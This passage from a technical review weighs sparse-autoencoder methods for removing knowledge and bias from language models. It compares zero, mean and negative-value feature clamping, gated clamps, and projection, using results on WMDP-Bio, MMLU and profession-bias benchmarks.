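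Ablation normally lowers accuracy, which makes the changes negative, yet the paper treats higher scores as better. The formula makes sense if $\Delta_{ij}$ is the size of the drop. If the largest drop in a targeted probe's accuracy is 30 percentage points and the largest drop in any other probe's is 4, the score is 0.26. A weaker removal that lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by 26 points and leaves the others unchanged gets the same score, so anyone judging a removal needs to know both drops.

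Because the classifier stays fixed in both tests, a high score doesn't show that a new classifier couldn't find the signal.

On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 features ablated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly beat standard ReLU ones. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. SCR scores for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs peaked when 20 to 100 features were active per token. Longer training added little to SCR, since SAEs reached 85% of their final score on average after a tenth of the training. On TPP, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached 80% of their final score at that point, but standard SAEs took 31% of the training to get there. Karvonen and colleagues report that the SCR findings also hold on Pythia-70M, and that they had to ablate more features in larger models before differences between SAEs appeared.

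Recent SCR scores on Pythia-70M are low. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated the 20 features most closely tied to gender at one layer. They compared one large SAE with two ways of combining eight smaller ones, bagging and boosting. Bagging averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different random starting weights, and boosting trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct.

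| Pair of professions | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Even the best of these ablations closed less than 7% of the gap, while SHIFT closed 86% on the same model and the same pair of professions. SHIFT removed more features and drew them from SAEs throughout the network. The experiments may also differ in when the classifier was trained. Gadgil and colleagues describe training it after the ablation, although they follow the SAEBench procedure. A classifier trained afresh on biased biographies can learn gender again from whatever remains, which would lower the score. We can't tell how much each difference contributes, but setting 20 well-chosen features to zero doesn't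 guarantee a repair.

### A biology answer that survived zero ablation

Zero ablation did worse in an early attempt to remove knowledge from a chat model. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues studied feature 9163, at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it. The feature fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its value reaches 10.88 on the WMDP-Bio questions but only 2.6 on ordinary web text.

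Zero ablation was tested on a question about why captive bats harbour less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct option mentions selective pressure, and the feature fires mainly on that option. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99.

Probabilities near 1 can hide large changes. If the correct option's score led the others by 10 and the ablation halved that lead, the probability would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so the scores before the softmax are worth recording. In this case they support the same conclusion as the probabilities, because Farrell and colleagues report that the correct answer's score began to fall only when they clamped the feature to somewhere between −10 and −15.

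Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective, but their detailed evidence covers one feature and one question. Their results with 10, 20 and 50 features all come from setting the features to negative values. The experiment shows that removing one closely related feature can leave the answer intact, but not that zeroing a large, well-chosen set would fail.

Later studies offer several explanations for why knowledge can remain after ablation. The dictionary may spread the concept over several features, other features may carry the same information, or the chosen feature may respond to the concept without causing the model's answer.

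### Concepts spread over several features

A larger dictionary often divides a concept more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Removing only one of the three leaves the other two working.

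Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because training rewards describing a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Removing "blue" takes one ablation in the small SAE but three in the large one, and each of those three also deletes the shape of the blue object. This kind of splitting therefore increases both leakage and side effects.

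Real features show the same pattern. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Removing every feature labelled "Germany" would probably leave some of that concept in the Einstein feature.

Small dictionaries miss some concepts altogether. When Leask and colleagues added features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, those unlike any existing feature (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction. The smaller SAE had left that information in its reconstruction error, so ablating its features could not remove it. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes, and anyone using SAEs to remove knowledge should do the same.

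Splitting doesn't explain everything, however. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares SAEs of equal size trained on the same layer of a vision model from different random starts. It ablates a feature in one SAE and, separately, its closest match in another. A pair passes if the squared difference between the resulting changes in the model's output is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

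When a single matching feature in the second SAE failed to reproduce the first ablation, combining several features rarely succeeded, although it should have if the second SAE had split the original feature among them. In the 70% setting, 1,790 of 2,560 pairs passed with a single match, 1,795 with combinations of up to eight features, and 1,852 with a weighted sum of all features in the second SAE.

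Two features can point the same way and still do different things because they fire on different tokens. The paper writes the mismatch between what two features add to a layer as

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If the directions and strengths match perfectly but $\rho$ is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. A rule based on this number wrongly predicted the effect on the output for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

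These results come from vision models, so the percentages may not apply to language models. They still suggest that a list of features to remove depends partly on the particular SAE training run. Repeating the selection with a second SAE is an easy precaution, and researchers can use the prediction rule to compare the two at the edited layer without running the rest of the model.

### Other features that carry the same information

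Removing every feature with the right label may still leave the information in other features. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a classifier of human actions depends on its most important features. They trained a linear probe on the 6,144 features of an SAE for the vision model DINOv2, set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and tested the same probe again.

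| Features set to zero | Standard SAE, top features | Standard SAE, random features | Temporal SAE, top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% |

The dataset has 174 action types, so uniform guessing would be about 0.6% accurate. In the standard SAE, removing the top 50 features lowered the probe's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. Removing 50 random features didn't lower it at all, so the choice of features mattered, but most of the signal was outside the top 50. In the temporal SAE, which was trained to keep the same features active from one video frame to the next, removing only ten features lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Redundancy therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up the activation.

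The recovery in accuracy between 10 and 100 features shows why a fixed probe can overstate how much information a removal eliminates. The top 100 features include the top 10, so any information that survives removing all 100 must also survive removing only the first 10. A fixed probe on the temporal SAE scored 10.9% after removing 10 features and 16.1% after removing 100, so at least 16.1% accuracy was still available in the first case. More than half of the 9.3-point drop at 10 features therefore came from disrupting the balance between the probe's positive and negative weights, and retraining the probe would have recovered at least that part.

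Bagging is a clearer case of redundancy because it creates duplicates deliberately. Each of its eight SAEs can learn a version of the same gender feature, and averaging the SAEs gives each version an eighth of its normal weight. A limit of 20 ablations would then be enough to remove all eight copies of only two features. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that leftover duplicates explain why bagging scored lowest on every pair of professions. They didn't test this by removing the duplicates, but boosting, which they designed to avoid such overlap, scored highest.

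### Features that respond to the concept without driving the answer

People often choose features by when they fire, as Farrell and colleagues did for unlearning. But a feature can fire reliably on a subject and still have little effect on the model's answers about it.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical measure of importance, based only on activations and outputs, selected 39 features for this kind of task. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.403, although this edit moved the activation only a quarter as far.

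They chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but a broader comparison supports it. On four language models, they picked sets of up to ten features per task and zeroed each set on prompts they had not used for the selection. Zeroing features picked by the weights of a linear probe changed the answer's log-probability by at most 0.03 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for features picked by their estimated effect on the answer. The estimate uses the same kind of gradient as SHIFT, which helps explain why SHIFT could succeed with 55 features. Because ablation can make an answer more or less likely, removal requires features whose ablation makes the unwanted answer less likely.

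Feature 9163 doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because a strong enough push along its direction changed the model's choice. More likely, the feature's normal contribution was small compared with everything else that favoured the correct option. By layer 9, earlier attention layers could also have copied information from that option to other tokens, where the feature doesn't fire. Telling these possibilities apart would require zeroing larger sets of features chosen by their effect on this question.

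### Zero and mean ablation compared

Zero and mean ablation differ most on tokens where a feature is inactive, because only mean ablation changes the feature's value there. Guo and colleagues measured how often this matters at the final token of a prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Of the 548 feature-task combinations in which zero ablation had a non-negligible estimated effect, 213 (39%) involved a feature that was never active on the final token.

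For these features, zero ablation can only work through earlier tokens, whose information reaches the final token through attention. The output of a probe that reads only the final token at the edited layer therefore stays the same, even though the model's answer may change. Mean ablation avoided this problem in all four models because it always edited the final token, but that edit inserts some of the concept where there was none.

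The average effect of each ablation has a simple approximation. At one token position, let $z$ be the feature's value, $r$ the reference average, and $g$ the amount by which a small step along the decoder direction raises the log-probability of the answer. Then

$$\text{zero ablation: } -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{cov}(z, g)$$

$$\text{mean ablation: } (r - \mathbb{E}[z])\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{cov}(z, g)$$

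and the total effect is the sum over positions. The covariance is large when the feature tends to fire on the prompts where the answer is most sensitive to it. Both ablations remove this part equally. They differ by $r\,\mathbb{E}[g]$, the average push that mean ablation keeps.

Suppose a feature has the value 4 on a quarter of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1, and $g$ is always 0.5. Zero ablation lowers the log-probability by 2 on the prompts where the feature fires and leaves the others unchanged. Mean ablation lowers it by 1.5 where the feature fires and raises it by 0.5 everywhere else, so the average change is zero. Someone looking only at the average would conclude the feature doesn't matter.

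Now suppose $g$ is 0.5 where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere. Zero ablation lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average and mean ablation by 0.375, so they nearly agree. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on when the answer is sensitive to the feature as well as on how often the feature fires.

Guo and colleagues found that both parts matter in practice. For zero ablation, the covariance was larger than the other term for 52% of features in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are based on gradient estimates, which had the same sign as the actual effect in 91–97% of single-feature zero ablations.

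Optimal ablation replaces $r$ with the least harmful constant. In the formula, this changes only the first term, so at this level of approximation it cannot remove more of the covariance. A retrained linear probe also does equally well whichever constant is applied to every token. Optimal ablation can therefore reduce side effects, but not what a probe can recover. The constant should come from retain text, because on forget text the least harmful value may preserve the unwanted answer.

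### Choosing between zero and the mean

Zero ablation is the better default for removing a feature that is inactive on most tokens. It leaves those tokens unchanged, so it doesn't insert the concept into unrelated text. The result also doesn't depend on a reference dataset.

Mean ablation is worth trying when a feature fires on most tokens, because later layers rarely receive a zero for such a feature and setting it to zero may disrupt them. The average should come from retain text and include tokens where the feature is inactive. If the texts follow a template, each position should have its own average. The edit should apply to every token, since applying it only where the feature fires lets a probe detect which tokens were edited.

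If the model still gives the same answers after both ablations, a different constant is unlikely to help. The next step is to choose features by their estimated effect on the answer, look for duplicates and related features in SAEs of other sizes, and ablate them together.

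## Clamping to negative values and what it costs the model

If zeroing a feature leaves the unwanted answer in place, the next option is to clamp the feature to a negative value. A sufficiently negative value can change the answer, but it also moves the activation outside its normal range. How much this harms the model depends mostly on how negative the value is and which inputs the clamp is applied to.

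### One feature at increasing strength

Farrell and colleagues clamped feature 9163, at layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, to a range of values from 0 down to −200 wherever it fired on the question about captive bats. The feature never exceeds 10.88 on the WMDP-Bio questions, so the strongest clamps are far outside its normal range.

| Clamp value | Answer to the bat question | Added loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
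| 0 | Correct option (A), probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| Down to −5 | Almost no change | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A starts to lose probability to C | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Still C | Grows by several orders of magnitude, but stays low |

Added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error over 50,000 tokens. Performance on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30. Clamping between −20 and −30 therefore flipped the answer with almost no measured harm to the model. Clamping below −20 only increased the added loss, so the best setting is the weakest one that reliably changes the answer.

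The model's new answer was a particular wrong option, chosen with near certainty, which doesn't look like forgetting. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should make a model's answers random, and replacing it with something false, which should make them consistently wrong. They could not say which is easier or more desirable.

Clamping the feature made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings of the options, leaving 5 correct, about as many as guessing would produce. For other features and questions, the number of orderings in which the answer changed ranged from 2 to 24, so one flipped answer is weak evidence.

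A clamp may have to go far below zero because later parts of the model partly cancel the edit. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four models that strongly influenced the model's true-or-false verdicts. Giving these neurons their values from the opposite case removed only 53–57% of the total effect. Many later components normally pushed against the verdict. They pushed against it less as the neurons' signal weakened, and when the edit was strong enough, they began to push toward the original verdict. Similar compensation could have preserved the bat answer when feature 9163 was at zero, but nobody has tested this for SAE features.

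The choice of feature also matters. Farrell and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen features that fire on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but caused large side effects. Only the biology features changed the answer with few side effects.

### Several features at once

Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it to remove more than one topic. They selected the features by how often each one fires on forget and retain text, and tried clamp values from −1 to −100. They compared the results with RMU models trained with a range of settings.

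At similar WMDP-Bio scores, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it added less loss on web text. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

The two measures of side effects probably disagree because they weight errors differently. Added loss is averaged over all tokens, and a clamp acts only where a selected feature fires, which is rare in ordinary text. A multiple-choice answer depends on one prediction at the end of the question, so a single large change to the activations earlier in the question can alter it. Checking only the loss on web text would therefore underestimate the damage.

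For the older gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features by their effect on the answers. For each question, they used gradients to estimate which 20 features most favoured the correct option, then set these features to −20 to see whether the answer changed. They discarded features that caused too many errors on unrelated questions. They also recommend checking the added loss, because 3–5% of features often add a huge amount of loss without improving unlearning.

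This method had slightly fewer side effects than selecting by firing frequency. However, it uses the test questions to choose the features, so it can overfit to them unless some questions are held back.

Clamping more features doesn't always have a larger effect. *PSF-Med* (2026) studies how often medical image models change their answer when someone rewords the question. Clamping one feature reduced these changes by 31%, but clamping five features together reduced them by only 10%. This clamp appears to subtract the feature's contribution, as zero ablation does, rather than push the feature's value below zero.

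Side effects can also fall and then rise as the number of clamped features grows. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) clamped features in LlavaGuard, a model that screens images for unsafe content, and then used an internal classifier to label harmless samples. The classifier labelled none of them harmless with one feature clamped, 99.4% with four, 100% with eight and none with sixteen.

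The classifier's inputs are the SAE features, so clamping may have caused it to misclassify without changing the model's answers as much. In Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell only from 82.6% with one feature to 80.2% with four. These results concern clamping in general rather than negative values specifically, but they are a reason to test every feature count instead of interpolating between two.

### Removal or disruption

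To test whether the direction in which clamping moves the model's activations matters, Farrell and colleagues clamped a randomly chosen feature to a large negative value whenever a selected biology feature fired, instead of clamping the biology feature itself.

If the edit works by acting on biology in particular, a random direction should be much less effective. If any large push works equally well, the edit detects biology and then disrupts the model in general. The model would then fail the questions without having lost any knowledge.

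Random directions worked as well as the real feature directions in gemma-2b-it, but in gemma-2-2b-it they removed far fewer correct answers and added more loss. Disruption is therefore enough to explain the unlearning in gemma-2b-it, while in gemma-2-2b-it the specific directions contributed a lot.

This is consistent with the bat experiment, which also used gemma-2b-it and found that random features worked badly. In that experiment, the random features also determined which tokens to push, whereas in the later control the biology features still determined this. Detecting the right tokens may therefore matter more in this model than pushing them in the right direction.

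We can't tell why the models differ, because the experiments also used different layers, SAEs and ways of selecting features. The result in gemma-2-2b-it doesn't show that the clamp erased knowledge, since pushing the model away from biology can cause wrong answers even if the knowledge remains. Cui and colleagues later restored almost all the answers that a WMDP-Bio clamp had flipped, with the clamp still active.

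A good control for the choice of features should use random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used this control for 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. Ablating those features greatly reduced the model's self-correction. Ablating three sets of 26 matched random features did not, although it affected the quality of the model's first attempts to a similar degree. Swapping the decoder directions is still needed to test the push separately from the detection.

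### Fixed values, negative multiples and partial suppression

Farrell and colleagues don't explain why fixed values caused fewer side effects than negative multiples, but the arithmetic suggests a reason.

Suppose one feature typically fires at 2 and another at 20. A shared multiplier of −10 would bring the weaker one to −20 but the stronger one to −200, whereas a fixed clamp sets both to −20. With several features, a shared multiplier can therefore push a few to very large negative values, and any of these that also fire on retained text will damage the model's output there.

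With a single well-chosen feature, multiplying activations by a negative number could disturb unrelated text less than clamping them to a fixed value. A multiplier of −2 would change feature 9163's activation from 10.88 to about −22 on its strongest biology token, and from 2.6 to only −5.2 on its strongest web token. A fixed clamp at −20 would set both to −20. The advantage of fixed values may therefore depend on using one setting for features of different strengths.

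Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used negative multiples to remove styles and objects from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from noise and refines it over many steps. At each step, their edit changes a selected feature's value $f$ to

$$f' = \gamma\,\mu_c\,f \quad \text{if } f > \mu$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. Here $\mu_c$ is the feature's average on images with the unwanted concept, $\mu$ its average over a mixed set of images, and $\gamma$ a negative number. The condition prevents the edit from acting on weak firings.

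The size of the negative value depends on both $f$ and $\mu_c$, so it grows quickly with the feature's scale. With $\gamma = -1$, $\mu_c = 2$ and $f = 3$, the new value is −6. If the feature generally fired twice as strongly, $\mu_c$ and $f$ would both double and the new value would be −24. Values of $\gamma$ for different concepts are therefore not directly comparable.

Cywiński and Deja used $\gamma = -1$ for all 50 styles but tuned it separately for each of the 20 objects, with values from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. They edited one feature per step for each style and about two for each object. They judged the results with image classifiers:

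| What they removed | Images no longer recognised as the concept | Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Objects | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

Removing an object was less reliable and more damaging. After removal, the classifier recognised the requested style in only 76.8% of images. SalUn, a fine-tuning method, did better on all three measures for objects, with 86.9%, 96.4% and 99.6%. The stronger multipliers may have contributed to the damage, but the object edits also used a different part of the network and a different SAE. Cywiński and Deja show that negative multiples can work well with separate tuning, but they don't show that these work better than fixed clamps.

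The edit also depends on the SAE having been trained on the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, the edit removed 99.8% of those styles and 51% of the others. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that SAeUron's SAEs can spread one concept over several features, as SAEs for language models do.

It may be possible to suppress some knowledge without clamping features to negative values. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on facts about invented authors, then tried to suppress what the models had learned about some of them. They selected between 50 and 500 features that fired more strongly on the target author than on the others and multiplied each by a factor between 1 and about 0.02, with the smallest factor for the feature most specific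 to the target.

They measured how much the edit increased the loss on the target author and divided this by the increase for the others. The ratio was above 1 on average for every model and dictionary size:

| Model | 4,000 features in the dictionary | 64,000 features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

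In the two largest models, a large dictionary made the suppression much more selective. This only somewhat weakens Farrell and colleagues' conclusion that negative values are necessary. A ratio of 6 could mean that the loss rose by 6 on the target author and 1 on the others, or by 0.06 and 0.01. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee that the model's preferred answer changes. Hatua and colleagues pass on the edited reconstruction without the reconstruction error, so part of the loss on both the target author and the others comes from the SAE itself.

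### Clamping only the relevant inputs

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts on any token where a selected feature fires, even if the rest of the text is harmless. A gate avoids some of this damage by first deciding whether the whole input is relevant. Muhamed and colleagues call their version Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). With their best settings for WMDP-Bio, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the forget and retain texts, and average each feature's squared activation over the tokens of each set.
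2. Divide the forget average by the retain average and keep the 5% of features with the highest ratio. From these, select the 20 with the highest forget average.
3. For each retain text, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. Set a threshold that only 5% of retain texts exceed.
4. Calculate the same share for each new input. If it is above the threshold, set all 20 features to −500 on every token. If not, run the model unedited.

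For an input $x$ with $T$ tokens and a selected set of features $S$, the share is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f_j(h_t) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in S\bigr]$$

where $f_j(h_t)$ is the value of feature $j$ on token $t$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If selected features fire on 30 tokens of a 100-token question, $\rho$ is 0.3. Farrell and colleagues' method would edit those 30 tokens. DSG edits either all 100 or none.

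Muhamed and colleagues use the share of tokens because a raw count mostly reflects the length of the text. They measured the distance between distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the share, Wikipedia text was 0.90 away from WMDP-Bio questions and 0.38 away from MMLU questions. With the raw count, the distances were 0.41 and 0.88, so the gate would have separated long texts from short ones better than harmless texts from hazardous ones. Because 0.38 is still a considerable distance, a threshold that flags 5% of Wikipedia texts may flag a different share of users' questions.

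They tested DSG on the 522 WMDP-Bio questions that gemma-2-2b-it originally answered correctly in every ordering. For each method, they report the settings with the lowest WMDP-Bio score among those that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU performance:

| Method | WMDP-Bio questions still correct | MMLU questions still correct | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
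| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 7.78 |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 7.21 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.22% | 99.03% | 7.33 |

DSG reduced accuracy to close to the 25% expected from guessing and had almost no effect on MMLU. RMU and the clamp without a gate left at least half of the answers correct. Three other fine-tuning methods and one that dampens selected weights left about 95% or more of them correct. DSG's lead doesn't seem to come from more tuning, since Muhamed and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for DSG and many more for RMU. The higher conversation score is hard to attribute to the method, because the unedited model handles conversations below the threshold.

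Of the 275 cybersecurity questions that the model originally answered correctly, it still answered 26.74% correctly after DSG, 52.73% after the ungated clamp and 88.00% after RMU. RMU is therefore not always better than an ungated clamp.

How complete the removal looks also depends on the type of test. Muhamed and colleagues trained the model on news articles and then used DSG to make it forget some of them. The model's score on questions about these articles fell from 29.51 to 0.44, but its score for reproducing their text fell only from 21.15 to 11.80. Some overlap with the original text would occur by chance, so not all of the remaining 11.80 is leakage.

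### What the gate contributes

Muhamed and colleagues tested the gate separately by clamping 20 or 30 features with and without it, at strengths from 10 to 500. Clamps stronger than 100 removed the biology answers without the gate, but they also lowered the MMLU score. With the gate, the MMLU score stayed above 99% of its original value, and the WMDP-Bio score fell at least as much.

The gate also made the clamp's strength matter less. With 10 to 20 features, a clamp of −25 was nearly as effective as the best setting, and results hardly changed between −100 and −500. With 30 features, strong clamps began to affect MMLU scores.

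Part of DSG's overall advantage comes from how it selects features rather than from its gate. In clamps without a gate, DSG's selection gave WMDP-Bio scores about 8% lower on average than Farrell and colleagues' selection at the same strengths, with similar MMLU scores.

The gate reduces side effects by leaving harmless inputs unedited. Any input it doesn't flag goes to the original model with all its knowledge available, so the gate doesn't improve removal on those inputs. Where DSG removed more answers than the ungated clamp at the same strength, it probably did so because it edits every token of a flagged question, including those where no selected feature fires. The experiment introduced the gate and the every-token edit together, so it can't separate their effects.

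Gating cannot affect more forget inputs than an ungated clamp, although Muhamed and colleagues present a proof that it can do so while affecting the same share of retain inputs. They count an input as affected if the clamp acts anywhere in it. An ungated clamp acts as soon as one selected feature fires on one token, so by this definition it is the same as a gate with a threshold of zero, and raising the threshold can only reduce the set of affected inputs. The experiments show that gating helps because a well-placed threshold spares many retain inputs but few forget inputs.

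Questions that the gate misses add to leakage. Suppose the gate misses 10% of the biology questions and the clamp reduces the model to guessing on the rest. If the model answers all of the missed questions correctly and a quarter of the others, it scores 32.5%. Under the same assumptions, DSG's score of 29.64% would correspond to missing about 6%. Lowering the gate's threshold could reduce this leakage, though it would also cause more false alarms. A stronger clamp would not help, because it has no effect on questions the gate misses.

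Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, dispense with the clamp altogether. Their method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on SAE features to recognise when a model is dealing with forbidden material, and then replaces the response with "I don't know." Leakage can come only from inputs the classifier misses, and side effects only from false alarms. If the classifier misses a share $\epsilon_f$ of forget inputs and wrongly flags a share $\epsilon_r$ of retain inputs, then

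$$\text{average leakage} \le \epsilon_f\,L_{\max}, \qquad \text{average side effects} \le \epsilon_r\,U_{\max}$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the worst possible leakage and damage on a single input.

ARIA reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 0% in two small models and lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell below chance because the models answered "I don't know", which is never one of the options. ARIA doesn't try to remove knowledge of cybersecurity, so the 0% isn't evidence that the models lost any. A low score from a gated clamp may not show lost knowledge either, because the gate may cause much of the drop.

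Other measurements showed that the model did not behave as if it had never learned the material. Li and colleagues compared the treated model's behavior on the invented authors with that of a model trained without the forget set. A statistical test easily distinguished the two, and ARIA did worse on this test than the fine-tuning methods.

Some of ARIA's false alarms came from the style of the training data. One feature in the classifier responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Matching the style of the forget and retain texts, or checking which features trigger the gate, could help prevent such false alarms.

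Clamping also slows models slightly. DSG slowed gemma-2-2b-it by 3.6–7.3%, almost all of it from running the SAE rather than the gate. SAeUron added about 10% to image generation time.

### Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tests two other ways to limit the damage, using layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, a base model without chat training. The first, Clamp Prime, uses the slightly raised firing threshold mentioned earlier. Its best version sets five features to −300. These features are labeled as relating to the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, disease transmission and respiratory conditions.

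Refusal Clamp monitors ten features, most of them related to disease. When any of them exceeds 0.05, the method sets a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

| Method | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Accuracy on MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.586 | 0.571 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.5834 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.2985 | 0.5517 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.2718 | 0.5352 |

Both clamps brought the WMDP-Bio score closer to chance than RMU did, but unlike RMU, they also lowered the MMLU score. The raised threshold may not explain Clamp Prime's result, because the published edits for its best version use a command that the paper defines as clamping every value above zero, which is Farrell and colleagues' original rule.

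Refusal Clamp's low score is not evidence that it removed biology knowledge, because it uses the disease features only as a trigger and leaves their values unchanged. It also pushes the refusal feature down, so if that feature is labeled correctly, the model should become less inclined to refuse. A push of this size along a direction unrelated to biology looks more like the random-direction control, where disruption alone could ruin the answers. Testing Refusal Clamp with random directions in place of the refusal feature would help show whether disruption explains the low score.

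The paper scores each method by multiplying the share of MMLU performance retained by the share of WMDP-Bio performance lost, both measured above guessing. Refusal Clamp ranks first with 0.823, followed by RMU with 0.807 and Clamp Prime with 0.796. Losing correct answers on WMDP-Bio raises the score whether the cause is forgetting or confusion. Refusal Clamp also ranks above RMU despite losing 12% of its above-chance MMLU performance, which many operators would not accept.

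### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

Refusal Clamp's 27.18% may look better than DSG's 29.64%, but the two numbers measure different things:

| Source | Model | WMDP-Bio questions scored | Score before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2b-it | 172 that the model reliably answers correctly | 100% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | 522 that the model reliably answers correctly | 100% |
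| *Don't Forget It!* | gemma-2-2b | All 1,273 | 58.6% |

On the full set, the unedited model already gets 41.4% of the questions wrong, and some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The baseline for DSG was 100%, on questions the model reliably knew. The MMLU scores differ in the same way, because Muhamed and colleagues count only questions that the model originally answered correctly in every ordering.

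Comparisons within one study are safer because all methods are tested on the same questions. DSG's WMDP-Bio accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than RMU's at nearly the same MMLU score. Clamp Prime scored only 1.7 points below RMU on WMDP-Bio and lost 3.2 points more on MMLU. These comparisons still depend on how well each study tuned RMU, and ranking DSG against Clamp Prime would require testing both on the same model and questions.

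## Projecting out decoder or encoder directions

Projection removes more or less of a concept depending on which direction is projected out. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the activation.

### The condition for linear erasure

Projection leaves nothing along the chosen directions, but any part of the concept at right angles to them passes through unchanged.

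*LEACE* gives the exact condition for hiding a concept from all linear probes. It covers every edit of the form $r(h) = Ph + b$, which includes all projections. Such an edit succeeds if and only if

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0$$

where $\Sigma_{hz}$ holds the covariance of each coordinate of the activation with each concept label. In other words, the edited activation must have zero covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, such as gender in the biographies data, only one vector matters: the difference $\delta$ between the two groups' average activations. An orthogonal projection meets the condition only if $\delta$ lies entirely within the removed directions.

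SAE training does not aim for this. It rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active features and never compares group averages. Averaging the SAE's decomposition of the activation over each group and subtracting gives

$$\delta = \sum_i \Delta_i\,v_i + \Delta_\varepsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the difference in its average value between the groups, and $\Delta_\varepsilon$ is the difference in the average reconstruction error. Every feature that fires more in one group contributes to $\delta$, whatever its label. In biographies, features for nursing fire more often for women. Someone could therefore project out a feature that represents gender perfectly and still leave gender readable from the nursing features.

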